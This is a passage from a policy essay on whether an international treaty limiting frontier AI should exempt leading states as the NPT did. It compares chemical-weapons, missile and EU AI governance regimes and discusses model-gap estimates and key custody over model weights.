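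*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes a similar contrast. The NPT limits a threat that already exists, whereas the draft agreement is meant to keep superintelligence from ever existing, so it forbids all parties from building one. It is also meant to prevent accidental development. Nobody builds a hydrogen bomb by accident, and the five nuclear-weapon states knew what they had. But AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a well-meaning government could break the limit unintentionally.

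The exemption makes much more sense if the aim is to keep capable models away from criminals or from a dozen more armies. Belfield, for example, asks how to stop developers from training frontier systems in countries where those systems are more likely to be unsafe and insecure. A treaty with that aim could leave American and Chinese models in place.

Even then, the leading states would need some duties. Article I of the NPT forbids the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models. Companies in both leading states now publish such weights. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Amazon published those of its Ergo model on 1 December. If the exempt states allowed this to continue, their own companies would defeat the treaty's purpose.

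Outsiders would not need keys to enforce a ban on publishing models, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. Theft is harder to detect, but a government could protect its models by encrypting them and keeping all the keys itself. A leading state could therefore refuse to give outsiders keys and still do most of what a treaty against the spread of models required.

### A line that keeps moving

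The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that tested a bomb before a set date, regardless of the bomb's quality. Leadership in AI, by contrast, is a matter of degree, and estimates of how far China is behind the frontier vary widely.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested one Chinese model in April. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) relied on an estimate of the general trend. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index that scores models from different years on one scale to find when a publicly available closed model first reached the Chinese model's score.

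| Source | Date | What it covers | Gap behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Finke | July 2026 | Chinese models in general | About 7 months |
| Raschka | 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, a month later | 93 days |

If a treaty exempted every country within six months of the frontier, China would have failed the test in April and passed it in November, partly because the two measurements used different methods. Both governments would have a strong interest in which benchmark the treaty named. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so a country might have to reveal a secret model to prove it was a leader.

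A country can also be close behind in one ability and far behind in another. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found a much larger gap. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. In another test of 41 software flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. By contrast, the later Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026).

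The parties could copy the NPT more closely by freezing the list on a fixed date. They might exempt countries whose developers had released a model scoring at least 320 on Raschka's index before 1 January 2027. The leading American model scored 368 in December 2026 and the leading Chinese model scored 337, so both countries would qualify.

A fixed date would settle who was on the list, but the list would soon mean little. A bomb from 1967 is still a terrible weapon, and India did not test a bomb until six years after the NPT opened for signature. The level that Claude Fable 5.1 reached at the beginning of September 2026 was available as a free download 64 days later. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. With enough chips, a country outside the privileged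 group can run a model as good as those the leaders had a few months ago, unless the leaders stop publishing such models.

A frozen list could also favour the wrong countries. If Indian developers overtook Chinese ones in 2030, the treaty would exempt China, in third place, and restrict India, in second. Letting latecomers qualify would solve that problem but reward them for racing to reach the threshold, which the NPT's backdated cutoff avoided.

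### The race between the leaders

An exemption for both leading states would not limit the competition between them. The NPT had the same gap. In the 18 years after it opened for signature, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from roughly 40,000 to about 70,000, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Cuts came later, mostly through agreements between those two countries.

Supporters of an exemption could reply that it was sensible to stop the spread first and then deal with the leaders. Controls on other countries might make a later bargain between Washington and Beijing easier. Finke thinks a likely reason for leaving an AI agreement would be that an outsider was catching up. The representative case is a country that obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building the facilities. Finke recommends four months' notice before withdrawal because the fastest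 frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If an earlier treaty had kept chips from such outsiders, the two leaders would have less reason to abandon limits on themselves.

The second step could take too long. The first agreement to eliminate a whole class of American and Soviet nuclear missiles came 19 years after the NPT, and a similar delay would be too long if dangerous AI arrives within a few years. The two leading states might also lose interest in the second step, because they would already be protected from latecomers without having given up anything themselves. Each is also more worried about the other than about any latecomer.

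### What the excluded countries could ask for

In return for countries agreeing not to acquire the bomb, Article IV of the NPT recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises help with it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, offers similar help with peaceful chemistry, according to Wasil and colleagues. An AI treaty could offer the excluded countries access to the leaders' models, or a share of the money those models earn.

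Those promises would be hard to enforce. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how governments could make believable commitments about AI, lists this as one of the main obstacles to such agreements. A leading state could stop sharing the benefits after the others had stopped developing their own models. A country that buys a nuclear reactor at least has it on its own soil, but access to a model on someone else's servers can end in an afternoon, as Europeans discovered in June 2026.

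The excluded countries would therefore want a stronger guarantee than a promise. They could ask for copies of the models in their own data centres, locked so that nobody could pass them on. Or they could ask for shares of the keys to the leaders' own models, so that they could retaliate if the leaders cut them off. A leading state that sought an exemption to avoid giving outsiders keys might then have to give them keys to get it.

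*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that developers build AI agents that obey their own government except when an instruction would break a particular treaty. If American and Chinese agents worked this way, other countries would have some protection without holding keys or watching every use. But the leading states would still train the agents, and outsiders would need a way to check that no version without the restriction was running elsewhere.

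A time limit might help the excluded countries more than any of this. The countries without nuclear weapons lost much of their leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely. An AI treaty could lapse after, say, five years unless the excluded countries voted to renew it. Those countries could also insist on deadlines for the leaders to show restraint, which Article VI of the NPT lacks.

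How much other countries could get from a treaty depends on what they could do without one. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have companies that the chip industry can't easily replace, so they could threaten to withhold supplies. The European Union could bar AI agents that didn't meet its standards from its market, an option *Treaty-Following AI* also mentions. Middle-sized countries could pool their money and build models together. A poor country without any of these advantages could download a published model, but would still need chips to run it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would deny chips capable of dangerous work to countries that didn't join, so many governments would not be entirely free to refuse.

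*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how writers on AI use nuclear history, notes that private organisations have a larger role in AI and that governments have no shared view of the danger like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Both differences would make it harder to persuade other states to accept an exemption. The NPT's exempt states owned their bombs, but companies own most frontier models and sell access to them. In 1967, West Germany resented the commercial advantage that unequal inspection gave to civil plants in the nuclear-weapon states. An AI exemption would give that kind of advantage to almost everything it covered, and governments that were not convinced of the danger would see it as little more than a commercial privilege.

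### Other ways to draw the line

The NPT is only one of several ways to handle powerful states. The agreements and laws below draw the line differently.

| Regime | What leading states accepted | Terms | Inspection or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) | A ban on possession, and destruction of their stocks | The same duties for every member | Inspection by an international body |
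| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1988–2019) | Destruction of a class of missiles | Equal duties for two rivals | Inspection by the rival, until 2001 |
| New START (2011–2026) | Limits on long-range nuclear forces | Equal limits, with up to 18 inspections a year on each side | Inspection by the rival |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Rules for American and Chinese companies selling in the EU | Military, defence and national security uses excluded | Control over sales in the EU, but not over use elsewhere |
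| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | General duties on human rights, which the United States signed and China did not | National security activities excluded, defence outside its scope | Neither; governments report on what they have done |

None of these gave a foreign body the power to switch off a leading state's own weapons. The Thor agreement came closer, but it gave the veto to an ally and covered only 60 warheads.

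### Chemical weapons: everyone disarms

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can bind the most heavily armed countries along with everyone else. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the convention bans possession as well as use, and requires members to destroy their weapons and the plants that made them under international inspection. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States had more than 29,000. Workers at a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition, a nerve-agent rocket, on 7 July 2023. By then, according to the OPCW (2023), its inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes worldwide. Rozei (2023), in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, names only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan as outside the convention.

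Members can also demand surprise visits to each other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a challenge inspection works like this:

1. A member that suspects another asks for an inspection of any place under that country's control.
2. The OPCW's head checks the request and tells the suspected country at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.
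3. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if three-quarters of all its members judge the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.
4. The suspected country must let the inspectors in, though it may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

A suspected country could stop the visit only if 31 of the council's 41 members voted to block it, and it couldn't vote itself. The inspection therefore goes ahead by default. Under key custody, delay or disagreement would keep the model locked, so an outside key is a larger concession than even this unusually strong form of inspection.

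The United States accepted these terms and then made an exception for itself. The U.S. Code lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and it forbids any inspection under the convention without authorisation from an American agency. If the owner of a site withholds consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first get a criminal search warrant from a judge.

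While Congress was still considering the legislation, Amy Smithson argued in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the president's exception contradicted the duty to accept inspections anywhere, and that other countries would copy it when the United States wanted to inspect them. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the convention's inspections, so the pressure for an exception came from legislators. A leading AI state's negotiators could similarly agree to a treaty and then see their legislature take back part of what they had promised.

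Nobody has tested Smithson's prediction. By 2021, more than two decades after the convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection. Governments may not have needed one, or they may have avoided asking because a refusal would damage the convention. Either way, the rule that looks toughest on paper is little evidence of how a leading state would respond to a real demand.

The United States had also begun destroying its chemical weapons before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. These weapons are dangerous to store and of limited use against soldiers in protective suits, so giving them up was a fairly small military sacrifice. But both leading AI states expect frontier models to become more useful. To treat the models like chemical weapons, their governments would have to believe that the models were too dangerous for anyone to own, and neither has said so.

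A ban also needs inspection to be effective. The Biological Weapons Convention binds every member equally but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a bioweapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

Even an established inspectorate relies on money from the countries it inspects. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States hadn't paid. The OPCW may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. In 1997, when the United States and Japan withheld funds, its director warned that inspections might soon stop. If an international key holder ran out of money, its service might stop too, leaving models that needed new permission locked. Every model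 owner would then depend on other governments to pay their dues.

### Missiles: rivals inspect each other

The INF Treaty let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's missile sites for 13 years. Up to 30 Americans at a time worked outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked what came out of its gates. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. These inspections were far more intrusive than anything the NPT requires of a nuclear-weapon state, and both leading powers accepted them because each got the same access in return.

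They also limited that access. The United States originally wanted the right to inspect almost anywhere, but retreated in 1987 as it became clear that the Soviet Union might accept and demand the same right in America. The chemical weapons talks went a similar way. Vice President George Bush proposed very broad challenge inspections in 1984, the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, and by 1991 the United States was asking for weaker ones. A leading state may therefore call most strongly for intrusive checks when it expects its rival to refuse them.

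Later treaties relied on similar visits. START I, in force from 1994, allowed inspectors to stay permanently at certain plants and check every vehicle big enough to carry a missile. New START replaced this with periodic inspections and exchanges of data. Wasil and colleagues suggest the change may have been made because permanent teams were expensive and the two countries trusted each other more. American and Russian officials settled disputes in a joint commission that decided by consensus, and no international body had a say.

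The inspections paused during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia formally stopped them in August 2022. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty in January 2023, and in February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States cancelled Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, though neither could check the other as well as before.

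When the inspections ended, each side lost information but kept full control of its missiles. The breakdown would have been much more dangerous if outsiders had held keys. If Russia had held a share of the key to American missiles, the United States could have lost the ability to use them in the quarrel over Ukraine. A leading AI state can accept mutual inspection knowing that its models will still work if relations collapse.

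### AI law: exempting activities

The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention exclude certain activities without naming any privileged countries. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU.) The exclusions are the same for Malta as for France.

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If someone later uses such a system for civilian purposes, the Act covers that use. For a general-purpose model on the European market, EU officials can demand information, run their own tests and, if necessary, order the company to withdraw it. An American company could therefore lose its European customers, but the US government could keep using the model at home.

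The Council of Europe's convention gives governments even more room. It excludes defence entirely. Members don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. The American signature shows that an administration could accept international rules on AI, but these rules were general, involved no inspections and left out the activities Washington guards most closely.

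This approach avoids two of the NPT's problems. Nobody has to decide which countries lead in AI, and no country has a lower legal status. In practice, the leading states would still get much of what a formal exemption would give them, and they would have less to justify to other countries.

However, excluding some activities from control by keys has the same problem as the exemption for military models. The AI Act can treat the same model differently in a hospital and in an army because it regulates how people use the model, but a lock on the weights has to open before anyone can use them.
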